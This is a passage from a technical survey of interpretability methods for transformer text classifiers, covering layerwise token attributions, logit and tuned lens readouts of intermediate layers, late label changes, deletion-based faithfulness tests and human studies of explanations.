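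In an MNLI pair that BERT labels as a contradiction, the word "never" stands out mostly from layer 7 on. In a positive film review, "liked" and "intrigued" have the highest attributions at most layers. A plausible reason is that "liked" suggests a positive review by itself, while "never" makes a contradiction only in combination with the other sentence. But these are two chosen examples, and GlobEnc's final correlation is slightly higher on MNLI as a whole than on SST-2, so there is no sign that the method does worse when words depend on each other.

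### Which layer gives the best ranking

If BERT's token ranking were complete after a few layers, we might expect all later layers to yield equally good rankings. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 IMDB film reviews by placing the noise after each of the twelve layers in turn, then deleting the top-ranked tokens. Deleting the tokens ranked highest at layers 8 and 9 lowered the predicted probability most, followed by those ranked highest at layer 1. Among the remaining layers, earlier ones generally gave better rankings.

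On this test the ranking from layer 6 was worse than the one from layer 1, so this isn't a plateau. Jiang and colleagues suggest that after layer 1 each vector still mostly represents its own word. This would also explain the decline in the following layers, because as words mix, a position's attribution is less informative about the word that started there. It wouldn't explain the recovery at layers 8 and 9, which they connect to early-exit experiments where stopping BERT at those layers reduced accuracy only slightly. The vectors there therefore probably contain much of what the classifier needs.

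Hou and Castanon (2023) address the mixing problem in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*. They multiply the vectors at a chosen layer by the gradient of the predicted class, so the result reflects only what happens above that layer and avoids the true-class problem. They then use the output layer from pre-training, which predicts words from vectors, to estimate which input words each position now represents, and distribute the scores among those words. The table gives their results for RoBERTa-base on SST-2. The figures summarise accuracy as the most important words are revealed, or as words are hidden from least to most important.

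| Layer | Revealing words (higher is better) | Hiding words (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, no decoding | 0.797 | 0.713 |
| 5 | 0.832 | 0.640 |
| 6 | 0.854 | 0.617 |
| 7 | 0.867 | 0.609 |
| 8 | 0.836 | 0.660 |
| Random order | 0.748 | 0.770 |

(The hiding test is described inconsistently in the paper. Hou and Castanon define it as hiding the least important words first, but they treat a faster fall in accuracy as better, which makes sense only if the most important words go first.)

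Layers 5 to 8 were the best on SST-2, and layers 6, 8 and 9 were the best on AG News, a set of news articles in four topics. Hou and Castanon conclude that the information in the later layers matters most for classification. They credit the later layers, even though their best layers are in the middle of the network, because the gradient at layer 7 covers only the layers above it.

This fits GlobEnc's curve fairly well, since the vectors already identify the important words by layer 6 or 7. It fits less well with the idea that nothing changes afterwards, because the results get worse at layer 8. But the decoding step could cause that decline, because the pre-training output layer was trained on final-layer vectors and may recover the original words less accurately as the vectors mix. The comparison with the embeddings is also uneven, because the embedding row uses no decoding.

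With the most recent of these methods, the change appears later still. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, apply integrated gradients to the vectors at every layer and combine the results with the gradients of the attention weights. They applied the method to one sentence, "This movie was absolutely amazing", in a BERT-base model trained on IMDB reviews. In layers 1 to 4 the attributions were low and nearly uniform across the words. They rose sharply in layers 5 to 8, where "absolutely" and "amazing" began to score higher than words such as "was". The attributions dipped at layer 10 and peaked at layer 12.

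One sentence can't establish a general pattern, and the height of such a curve is hard to interpret. Before any rescaling, integrated gradients at layer $\ell$ have a fixed total:

$$\sum_t R_t^{(\ell)} = y_c(x) - y_c(\text{baseline}_\ell)$$

Here $R_t^{(\ell)}$ is the attribution of position $t$, and the baseline is a neutral set of vectors at that layer. The first term on the right is the model's final score for the class, which is the same at every layer, so the total can change between layers only if the baseline's score changes. Any other growth must come from the normalisation or the attention gradients that Mersha and Kalita add. The full method also multiplies its matrices across layers, and these can contain negative numbers, so the proof about rollout doesn't carry over directly.

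The order of the words matters more here than the height of the curve. The two sentiment words reach the top of the ranking in layers 5 to 8, which overlap with the layers where GlobEnc's curve levels off, and they are still at the top in layer 12. For this sentence, the late rise is consistent with a ranking that had settled by layer 8 while the attributions kept growing.

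## Whether late changes of label are made by the model or by the readout

Late flips raise the same doubt as the plateau, since they too may come from the way researchers measure them.

Suppose a readout at layer 8 labels the running example negative, but the final label is positive. Two different causes could produce this same recorded flip. The last four layers may have moved the CLS vector across the boundary between the classes, or the vector at layer 8 may already have contained everything that leads to a positive label, and the readout decoded it incorrectly.

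### What a flip shows under each readout

When the network is frozen, as in Kaya and colleagues' main case study, both labels in a flip come from the same network. But the added classifiers learn from the true labels and can use any pattern in a vector that helps them, including patterns that later layers ignore. If such a classifier labels a review correctly and the network doesn't, the vector contained enough information for the right label, but the network might not have given that label if it had stopped there.

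A useful control is to train the same kind of classifier on the last layer's vectors. If it also labels the review correctly, the last layer still contained the information, and the network's own head failed to use it.

Zhou and colleagues trained the classifiers jointly with the network, which removes much of the doubt about weak readouts because each layer learns to produce vectors that its classifier can use. A flip then means that two classifiers, both trained to give the right label, gave different labels. But the flip rate describes the jointly trained network, and an ordinarily fine-tuned BERT might have more or fewer late flips.

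The logit lens needs no training. For an earlier state $h_\ell$, it computes

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U\, \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

The logit lens applies $W_U$, the matrix that turns a state into one score per vocabulary token, to the states of earlier layers. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) argue that a correct answer from the logit lens is more meaningful than one from a trained classifier. Such an answer shows that the state encodes the answer in a direction the model later uses to produce its output. A wrong answer from the lens is less informative, because an early layer may hold the same information in other directions, which only later layers convert into the ones used for output.

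The tuned lens tries to correct for this with a learned linear map at each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the tuned lens's output as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. It doesn't use the true labels, so the lens can't learn the task from them, but it can learn to predict what the later layers will do. If a pattern at layer 8 nearly always leads to a positive label at layer 12, the lens can give a positive label at layer 8, even though the model needs four more layers to reach it. So although the logit lens tends to show false flips, the tuned lens may miss real ones.

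The two lenses can give very different results for the same states. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) applied both to language models predicting the next token in Wikipedia passages. With the tuned lens, the top token at layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third at the final layer. With the logit lens, the top tokens at early layers were mostly outside the thousand most common.

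Gupta and colleagues trust the tuned lens and interpret the common tokens as the model's early guesses. But the guesses could come from the lens. If a lens can extract no information from a vector, it minimizes its training loss by returning the average final distribution, whose top entry is a very common token. To test for a training bias, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with the contribution of the word "the" to the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, though it covers only one word.

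### What misreading looks like

A weak readout leaves a recognisable pattern. Suppose a two-class network's label never changes after layer 6, but the readout there misreads a random share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs. If the network's final accuracy is $a$, the apparent flips are

$$\text{harmful} = \varepsilon(1-a), \qquad \text{helpful} = \varepsilon a$$

With $a = 0.92$, roughly BERT's accuracy on SST-2, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the readout produces 0.8% harmful flips and 9.2% helpful ones. Its accuracy at layer 6 is 83.6%, so the later layers seem to add more than eight points even though they change no labels.

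Random errors in the readout pull measured accuracy towards chance, so they can't easily make layer 6 look more accurate than a final layer that is above chance. A fall in accuracy with depth is therefore better evidence of a change inside the model than a count of label changes is.

There are two exceptions. A classifier trained on true labels may be more accurate than the network's own head. If the network's final accuracy is below chance, even a readout that guesses at random will seem to have been right more often than the final output.

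### Right at some layer

Counting an input whenever at least one intermediate layer had the right label, as Kaya and colleagues did, leaves room for luck. With $K$ classes and $n$ independent, uniform guesses, the probability that at least one is right is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^n$$

| Classes | Guesses | At least one right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 98.4% |
| 2 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 11 | 98.8% |
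| 200 | 6 | 3.0% |

Their image result holds up in this comparison. With six classifiers and 200 classes, guessing would have labelled 3% of the final errors correctly at some earlier stage, and their network did so for about 39%.

A similar figure from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAEE*, is harder to interpret. They used RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer relative of BERT, without fine-tuning. For a film review, they appended "It was" and a masked word, and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" there. They applied the same output head to the earlier layers. When the final label was wrong, at least one intermediate layer gave the right one in an average of 90.66% of cases.

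The 90.66% figure doesn't show that the model usually finds the right label and then loses it, because random guessing would score higher. If the label at each of the 23 earlier layers were chosen by coin flip, at least one would be right for all but about one review in eight million. With random guesses among six classes, at least one would be right more than 98% of the time. In a two-class task, 90.66% equals what 3.4 independent coin flips would achieve. The figure can't show that the earlier layers contain information, and because the layers aren't independent, falling below the chance baseline doesn't show that they contain none.

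With two classes, if the final label is wrong, any earlier layer that disagrees with it is right. The natural comparison is therefore how often some earlier layer disagrees with a correct final label. If that also happens about 90% of the time, the finding is only that labels vary from layer to layer. Huang and colleagues don't report how often it happens.

A more demanding test is to choose the layer without knowing the correct label. Huang and colleagues' method looks up the 12 most similar training examples, finds the layers that labelled them correctly and confidently, and stops at the layer with the most support. On SST-2 this raised accuracy from 83.6% to 84.6%. If the 90.66% applies to SST-2, choosing the best layer for each input would have raised accuracy to 98.5%, so the method gained about one of a possible 15 percentage points.

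The gains are much larger on some other tasks. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 84.1% on one that separates subjective from objective sentences. But the lookup uses the true labels of the training examples. If one layer labels nearly every sentence "subjective" and another labels nearly every sentence "objective", picking the layer that was right for similar sentences amounts to copying those sentences' label.

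On the same task, the accuracy of a larger model, Gemma-7B, rose from 48.1% to 90.2%, with an average exit at layer 0.51 out of 28. The model has done almost no processing of the sentence at that depth, which suggests that most of the classification comes from the lookup.

### Removing the heads that change the answer

Halawi and colleagues went further than reading intermediate labels. They changed the model and measured the effect on its final output.

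The language models received prompts that contained up to 40 labelled examples, followed by a new input to classify. In some prompts all the example labels were right. In others they were consistently wrong; for instance, every positive review was marked negative and every negative one positive. The tests covered 14 datasets, including SST-2, paraphrase detection, hate speech and news topics, and 11 models with between 410 million and 20 billion parameters. The scores were adjusted for each model's general preference for one label over another, to reduce the effect of a prompt's wording.

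At early layers, the logit lens gave similar accuracy for prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with false ones. On tasks with more than two classes, the model increasingly predicted the particular wrong label that the false examples had taught, and after 40 examples it did so twice as often as with none.

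They then set the output of parts of the late layers to zero. The late layers are those after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the 14 datasets, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct examples, full model | 54.2 | 65.5 | 61.7 |
| False examples, full model | 42.0 | 37.4 | 45.2 |
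| False examples, no late layers | 44.6 | 47.7 | 46.1 |
| False examples, no late attention | 46.1 | 47.6 | 44.4 |
| False examples, no late feed-forward | 42.9 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

Switching off all the late layers is the same as reading the earlier state with the logit lens, so that row alone can't show whether the readout causes the late changes of label. The row without late attention is better evidence, because the late feed-forward blocks still run and the label comes from the model's normal final layer. GPT-J still gains ten points in that row, but it gains almost nothing when the late feed-forward blocks are removed instead. The late attention heads, which bring in information from elsewhere in the prompt, therefore cause much of the late change in GPT-J.

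Late attention doesn't account for most of the accuracy lost to false examples. These examples lower GPT-J's accuracy by 28 points, and removing late attention restores 10 points, or about a third of the loss. That is almost the full gain from stopping early. Removing late attention also restores about a third of the loss in GPT2-XL, but none in GPT-NeoX.

A weak readout can't easily explain the GPT-J result. Going by the number of classes in each dataset, guessing would average roughly 36% accuracy. Given false examples, the full model scores barely above that, but the readout at layer 16 scores more than ten points higher.

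In a variant of the experiment, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Accuracy with false examples still fell in later layers, but the early readings on SST-2 were no better than chance. Accuracy would have fallen in the same way if those early readings were pure noise, so in this variant the fall alone doesn't show that the model had the right label and lost it.

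They also identified individual heads. In a toy task the model sorts words into plants, sports and animals, and the false examples might label "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport". When the next word is "beet", some late heads attend to the label "sport" after the earlier vegetables. To find such heads, Halawi and colleagues computed

$$\text{PM} = \sum_{\text{same class}} \text{Att}(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{\text{other classes}} \text{Att}(x, y_i)$$

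where $\text{Att}(x, y_i)$ is the head's attention from the new input to the label of example $i$, and $K$ is the number of labels. With three labels, a head that puts 0.5 of its attention on labels after vegetables and 0.2 on the other labels gets 0.5 − 0.2/2 = 0.4.

Removing the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false examples by an average of 38.9% on the 14 real datasets. Removing five random heads had little effect. The heads were selected using only the toy task, so they seem to copy labels in general. Applying the output layer to what the heads write into the state confirmed this. On average, they raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while random heads raised neither label's score more than the other's.

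Halawi and colleagues acknowledge that setting a head's output to zero can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to copying, and they suggest substituting the head's average output instead. But disruption should normally lower accuracy, and here accuracy rose.

In this flip, the late heads change the label by bringing in new information from the false-label tokens in the prompt, which differs from what GlobEnc's warning suggests. A token ranking computed layer by layer would probably show those tokens rising at the same depth. Halawi and colleagues didn't compute one, but their results are better evidence that labels and rankings can both change late than that a label changes while the ranking stays fixed.

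### Late answers in newer language models

*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* reports the same fall in accuracy on newer models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3. It also tests two LayerSkip models, which are versions of Llama with extra pre-training that improves their intermediate states for early exit. A fall in accuracy in those models would be harder to attribute to a weak readout.

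The meaning of an early answer is less clear when the prompt is not misleading. Gupta and colleagues gave four models a few correct examples and tracked how the possible answers ranked at each layer. The valid options rose to the top of the vocabulary in the first half of the network, then changed order among themselves in the second half. On sentiment questions, Pythia-6.9B favoured "positive" on average at nearly every layer until the last. On multiple-choice questions, it favoured option A in the middle layers.

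An early "positive" may thus be a default that the model outputs before it has used much of the review. In that case, if the final answer is "negative", the readout shows a late flip even though the early "positive" was not based on evidence in the review.

An intervention by Gupta and colleagues supports the division into two phases. They took the state at the answer position of a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered A, B, C or D. Beyond a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. In three of the four models, the depth of this switch matched where the tuned lens first showed only valid options at the top.

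In the fourth model, Llama 3, the lens placed the switch too late because the invalid answer "neutral" stayed among the top tokens. The experiment shows when a model commits to a set of possible answers, but not when it chooses one of them.

In *Layer-Level Control of Language Model Execution in Agent Frameworks*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 yes/no, multiple-choice and scoring questions to Qwen3-8B, a more recent model with 36 layers. They compared the top token at each layer with the final one.

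| Layer | Same top token as at the end |
|---|---|
| 23 | 0.2% |
| 28 | 6.3% |
| 30 | 12.8% |
| 32 | 32.4% |
| 33 | 63.4% |
| 34 | 61.3% |
| 35 | 78.4% |

One layer before the end, the answer still differs from the final one for more than a fifth of the questions. Layer 34 has 106 fewer matches than layer 33, so for at least 106 questions the answer matched the final one at layer 33 but not at layer 34.

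However, these matches compare the top token across the whole vocabulary, so a mismatch need not mean a different class. If the top token is "Yes" or a line break at layer 35 and "yes" at layer 36, the count records a change, although the model may have ranked yes above no throughout. Also, a language model wrote most of the questions under instructions that they didn't have to be answerable, so for many there may be no good reason to prefer one option. Khan and Tiwari compared only the permitted options and found that removing Laya's last two layers changed 1.5% of its decisions on public benchmarks. The two models are very different, but the counting method probably explains some of the gap between 1.5% and more than 20%.

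Guan and colleagues also show that the output layer can miss much of the information in an intermediate layer. On a separate benchmark of 231 questions, they stopped Qwen3-8B at layer 23 and used its own output layer to choose among the permitted answers, which gave 36.8% accuracy. When they instead converted the layer 23 states with a trained map and passed them through the last 13 layers of a much smaller model, accuracy was 64.5%. The small model on its own reached 48.1% and the full Qwen3-8B 70.6%. Most of the information the large model needed was evidently present at layer 23 in a form its output layer couldn't use. The small model's layers may have done some of the remaining computation, but they couldn't have reached 64.5% from the question alone.

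Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimLens*, get a similar result without training a map. At a chosen layer, they keep only the start token and the last token of the prompt, where the answer will appear, and run those two through the remaining layers. On ARC, a set of school science questions, this readout matched the full model's accuracy by layer 18, while the logit lens only began to improve at layer 21.

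The difference is most striking on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. At layer 16 of LLaMA-7B, the logit lens was right 0% of the time and SimLens 84.9%. A readout that only confused yes with no would still get some questions right, so the logit lens's top token at that depth probably wasn't an answer word at all, and it would be a mistake to count these cases as late flips.

SimLens shows that the layers after layer 16 or 18 can reach the answer without taking anything more from the other words of the prompt. Similarly, Modarressi and colleagues inferred from their plateau that the last layers mostly work on information that has already been collected. SimLens doesn't prove that the model had chosen its answer by layer 16 or 18, because the remaining layers still process the two states. The answer may become readable only during that processing, even if the set of important words no longer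 changes.

One result in the same paper does suggest a real loss of accuracy in the late layers. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-8B was right 63.0% of the time at full depth, but 71.9% of the time when Ma and colleagues applied the logit lens at layer 29. SimLens, starting from layer 18, reached 72.1%. These two very different readouts were both about nine points more accurate than the model's final answer.

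SimLens also runs the last layers, so those layers don't lower accuracy when they process only the two states. The drop in accuracy seems to depend on the information they draw from the rest of the prompt, as in Halawi and colleagues' experiments. But this is one of six comparisons, and in the other five the best layer and the last differ by less than about one point. Choosing the best of many layers after the fact also makes the early readings look slightly more accurate than they are.

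*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) introduces a newer method that divides a token's final probability among the layers, with a negative share for any layer that lowers it. In an example from a small Llama model, the word "capital" reached a probability of about 0.99 by layer 13, fell to 0.91 at layer 14, and recovered at layer 15. This shows that a layer can lower an answer's probability without changing the answer. The shares add up exactly, but each is just the difference between two logit-lens readings, so the method inherits the logit lens's errors. Nguyen proposes to check the method by removing layers and seeing whether the probability falls where the method predicts.

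### Answers that are fixed before the last layer

Other work finds that the top prediction often stops changing well before the last layer. *Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) studies "saturation", the point after which the logit lens gives the same top token at every remaining layer. In 60,000 tokens of news text, the top token in the 48-layer GPT2-XL tended to stop changing first, then the second, then the third.

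Lioubashevski and colleagues found the same order in a 24-layer image classifier, where the top class tended to be settled before the second. This classifier resembles BERT more than the language models do, because it is an encoder with a CLS vector, and the researchers read that vector with the model's own class head.

These results don't show how often labels are settled early, because Lioubashevski and colleagues only included cases where the top prediction was fixed within the first 85% of the layers. In Qwen3-8B that cutoff falls just after layer 30. An answer fixed by then must match the final answer at layer 30, which was true for only 12.8% of Guan and colleagues' questions. At most 61.3% of answers could have been fixed by layer 33, because that is the share that matched at layer 34. Both percentages are for matches across the whole vocabulary, so they could be much higher if only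 the class labels were compared.

The order in which predictions settle isn't strong evidence about decisions either, because it also appears, in weaker form, in a GPT2-XL with random weights. That network has learned nothing, so part of the pattern must come from the architecture.

The residual connection is a likely cause. Each layer adds to a running sum, and as the sum grows, a single addition changes it proportionally less. Large gaps between scores are the first to become too large to reverse, while small ones can still reverse near the end. If this is right, late label changes should be most common where the top two classes are nearly tied, which fits Khan and Tiwari's results for close decisions.

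## Whether a token ranking lets anyone predict or change the label

If the top-ranked tokens are the reason for a label, removing them should change the label, and a person who sees only those tokens should be able to predict it. Both checks test the ranking against the trained model's final label, so neither needs a readout at an intermediate layer.

### Removing the top tokens

A deletion test removes tokens in ranked order and records what happens to the label or its probability. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the two most common scores, which date from 2020. Let $r$ be the top-ranked tokens of a text $x$, and $p$ the model's probability for the label it gave to the full text. Then

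$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is high if the model loses confidence without the top tokens. Sufficiency is low if the model stays confident with only the top tokens, so a lower score is better. A third measure is the number or fraction of tokens one has to remove, starting from the top of the ranking, before the label changes.

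The third measure can disagree with the other two. In a two-class task, a fall in the predicted label's probability from 0.99 to 0.60 leaves the label unchanged, while a much smaller fall from 0.52 to 0.48 changes it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) scores deletion by label changes and notes that a method that directly measures changes in probability need not score best.

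Review A from the earlier example had contributions of +3.0, −2.0, −1.5 and −0.5, which add up to −1.0 and so give a negative label. If the model is additive, so that removing a token subtracts its contribution, the probabilities are as follows.

| Tokens kept | Sum | Label | Probability of negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | −1.0 | negative | 0.73 |
| All but the first (+3.0) | −4.0 | negative | 0.98 |
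| All but the second (−2.0) | +1.0 | positive | 0.27 |
| Only the first | +3.0 | positive | 0.05 |
| Only the second | −2.0 | negative | 0.88 |

Removing the top token makes the model more certain of its original label. If we keep deleting tokens in order of attribution size, the sum goes from −4.0 to −2.0 to −0.5, and the label stays negative until no tokens are left. If we instead start with the second token, which most favours the negative label, one deletion changes the label. The attributions are exactly right in both cases, and only the order of deletion differs.

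Some studies, such as *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), rank tokens by absolute value before masking them. Such a ranking can put every token that matters near the top and still get a poor deletion score.

In the last row of the table, sufficiency is 0.73 − 0.88 = −0.15, so the model is more confident with one token than with the whole review. Real models do this too. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested five attribution methods on 100 inputs to a small decision model. On spotting medical emergencies, the best sufficiency score was −0.124, so the top words alone gave a higher probability than the full description of the patient. The paper attributes this to neutral filler and confounding sentences that dilute the model's certainty.

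### How many have to go

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) counted how many attention weights they had to set to zero before the label changed. They started with the largest weights and rescaled the others to sum to one, but did not delete the words themselves. None of their models was a transformer. They were topic and review-rating classifiers with five or ten classes, and each used a final attention layer to summarize the document. Some had recurrent or convolutional encoders below that layer, and others had no encoder.

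In one set of Serrano and Smith's models, the final attention layer weighs whole sentences. For 8.7% of Yahoo questions, removing the top-weighted sentence changed the label but removing a random one did not. Neither removal changed the label for 89.6% of Yahoo questions, or for 84% to 88% of inputs in the other three datasets. Serrano and Smith suggest that evidence for a label often appears in several places. For example, more than one sentence in a question about sport may indicate its topic.

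Removing more attention weights often did little to change the label. For some combinations of model, dataset and ranking, the median input kept its label until nearly every weight was gone, even excluding inputs whose label never changed. Other rankings worked better than ranking by attention. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, removing weights in order of gradient changed the label with fewer removals for more than half of the inputs.

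The late changes were most pronounced in models with recurrent encoders, which mix each word's information into the vectors of other words. In models without an encoder, labels changed after far fewer deletions. Transformers such as BERT also mix information between tokens, but their labels need not change late when words are deleted from the input. Deleting a word removes all of its information, whereas setting its attention weight to zero leaves the information that has already spread to other positions.

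Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, deleted the words themselves. One of their encoders was BERT with an extra attention layer on top. Averaged over five datasets, removing the token ranked highest by attention or its gradients changed only 4.8% to 5.7% of BERT's labels. Changing a label required removing 52% to 59% of the tokens on average.

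Better rankings need fewer deletions to change the label. The next table gives the average fraction of tokens removed from BERT's input under three rankings that don't use attention weights, for one of the study's two types of attention layer. Word omission deletes words one at a time and ranks them by how much the probability of the predicted label falls.

| Dataset | Average words | Word omission | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
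|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 20 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 185 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| AG News (topics) | 34 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| ADR (tweets about drug reactions) | 22 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Even with the best of these rankings, changing the label requires deleting about six words of a 20-word SST review, or about 43 words of an IMDB review, so it would be strange to call the top-ranked word the reason for the label. For the tweets, one has to delete most of the text, which leaves little to classify.

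Word omission, which reruns the model with each word removed in turn, did better here than both gradient methods on every dataset except AG News. But with the recurrent encoders in the same study, integrated gradients usually did as well as word omission or better.

Chrysostomou and Aletras's own proposal brings the fraction down to 0.22 on SST and 0.07 on IMDB. But it adds learned weights for each vocabulary word to the classifier, so the comparison is between the altered classifier and the unaltered one. Fewer deletions could mean that the ranking is better or that the new model relies on fewer words. Edin and colleagues warn about such comparisons because the best and worst deletion scores that any ranking could reach depend on the model, so scores from two models aren't on the same scale.

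### A ranking read upside down

In *Contrast-CAT*, Han, Lee and Lee (2025) tested 12 attribution methods on a fixed BERT-base model. They deleted between 10% and 90% of the tokens, removing the highest-ranked first in one run and the lowest-ranked first in another, and measured the area under the curve of the fall in probability. A good ranking has a large area in the first run and a small one in the second. They also computed each method's ranking for two different classes and correlated the two rankings. These are some of the results for SST-2.

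| Method | Top tokens first | Bottom tokens first | Correlation between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.386 | 0.249 | 1.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.329 | 0.373 | 1.00 |
| AttCAT | 0.461 | 0.205 | below 0.05 |
| Attention × its gradient | 0.109 | 0.681 | below 0.05 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.654 | 0.147 | below 0.05 |

For attention rollout, the tokens at the bottom matter slightly more to the label than those at the top. Its ranking is also identical whichever class one asks about, which is unavoidable because no class enters the calculation. (This is rollout with raw attention weights. Han and colleagues didn't test GlobEnc, but its calculation doesn't involve a class either.)

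Attention times its gradient, in the fourth row, scores poorly apparently because it finds the right words but gives them the wrong sign. Removing a ranking's bottom tokens first is the same as reversing the ranking and removing the top ones first, so the reversed ranking would score 0.681 and 0.109. That beats Contrast-CAT in both columns, and on the other three datasets the reversed ranking would be roughly level with it. Han and colleagues don't comment on this. As with review A, a deletion score can depend more on the direction of a ranking than on which words it picks out.

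Contrast-CAT's final test is a deletion test, and the method also uses one to build its ranking. It produces many candidate attributions for each input, runs a deletion test on them, discards those with a weak effect and averages the rest. This is a legitimate way to build a ranking that changes the label, but outperforming other methods on the measure it selects for is less impressive than outperforming them on a different one.

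One can also change a label by rewriting the text, which is less blunt than deleting tokens. *iFlip* (2026) produces edited texts that should get a different label, and refines them over several rounds of feedback. In runs with the language model OLMo2-7B, feedback about confidence changed the label of 68% of IMDB reviews, and feedback from three attribution methods changed 86% to 92%. On AG News the gain was smaller, from 51% to between 56% and 61%. Attributions therefore help change labels, although part of the gain may come from pointing out words at all, regardless of how they are ranked.

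### Text unlike anything in training

The main objection to deletion tests is that they feed the model strange text. Removing "deep" and "meaningful" from the running example leaves "a and film," and BERT has probably never seen a review like that. If the probability of the positive label falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the broken sentence, and the score doesn't show which. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) repeats this objection and adds that the network has redundant pathways, so its prediction may stay the same even when a feature it used is removed.

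One reply is to compare the ranking with a random order. Random deletion also breaks sentences, so only the fall in probability beyond what it causes supports the ranking. In Abbasi and colleagues' masking test on SST-2, masking tokens in DecompX's order lowered the probability more than twice as much as masking them in a random order. Broken text can't easily explain the whole difference, but it could explain some of it, because a sentence without its adjectives may be odd in a different way from one missing random words.

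Another reply is to remove words in a way that keeps the input closer to the model's training inputs. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights so that the document vector wouldn't shrink in a way that never occurred in training. With BERT, one can replace words with the mask token, which is used in pre-training but not in ordinary fine-tuning. The choice of method can matter a lot. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, the best sufficiency on medical emergencies goes from −0.124 to −0.028 when mask tokens replace the removed words. Most of the apparent gain in confidence therefore depended on how the researchers removed the other words.

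One can also retrain the model on texts with deletions, an option that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes in its general scheme for evaluating attributions. The shortened texts then resemble the model's training data, but the retrained model is different and may learn to use words that the original ignored.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, take a different view of the odd sentences in their own experiments. They argue that the model will respond to such inputs in some way, and they want to assess all of its possible behaviour. This is a good reason to include the sentences if the question is what the model does when the words change, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use a deletion as evidence of how the model processed the original sentence.

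Mihaila prefers to score methods by how well they agree with words that people marked as reasons. His own method, a small network that learns from such markings, does best on this test, with an F1 score of 0.398 on SST-2 compared with 0.350 for the next best. But he evaluates methods only on inputs that BERT labels correctly. A method could therefore do well by finding words that fit the true label, and the test does not measure whether it can explain a wrong one.

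### Naming the label from an explanation

The other check is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do. Hase and Bansal tested this on 32 students with two tasks. In the forward task, the students studied 16 inputs with the model's labels and then predicted its labels for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 inputs with explanations and predicted the labels for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual task, they saw an input, the model's label and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's label for the edited version, first without and then with an explanation of the original.

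The explanations never concerned the input whose label the students had to predict, so they couldn't reveal the answer. The model got half of the forward inputs wrong, which kept students from scoring well by ignoring the model and judging the review themselves. If a model is right 92% of the time, someone who always names the true label will match it 92% of the time, but only 50% of the time on a set where the model gets half the inputs wrong.

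The text classifier was a recurrent network that classified film reviews with 81% accuracy. LIME, the study's word-attribution method, fits a small linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. The students received five words with signed weights from LIME. The table shows the change in their accuracy over both tasks, in percentage points with 95% intervals. The last column shows results for a classifier that predicts people's income from tables of facts about them.

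| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor (rules) | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype (similar examples) | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary (edits that change the label) | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

On text, no explanation clearly helped, but the intervals are wide enough to allow a gain of ten points, so LIME may still be useful for reviews. The positive results also deserve some caution, because Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, counting a second grouping by type of task, and only two reach the usual 5% threshold. Chance alone would produce about one.

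In one of their failures, the model gave a positive label to "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". Replacing "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" made the label negative. LIME had listed all three original words, but with weights below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91. Those weights gave the students no reason to expect that changing the words would change the label, and only 7 of 13 answers were right after the students had seen explanations. The students also couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones. On text, a rating one point higher went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

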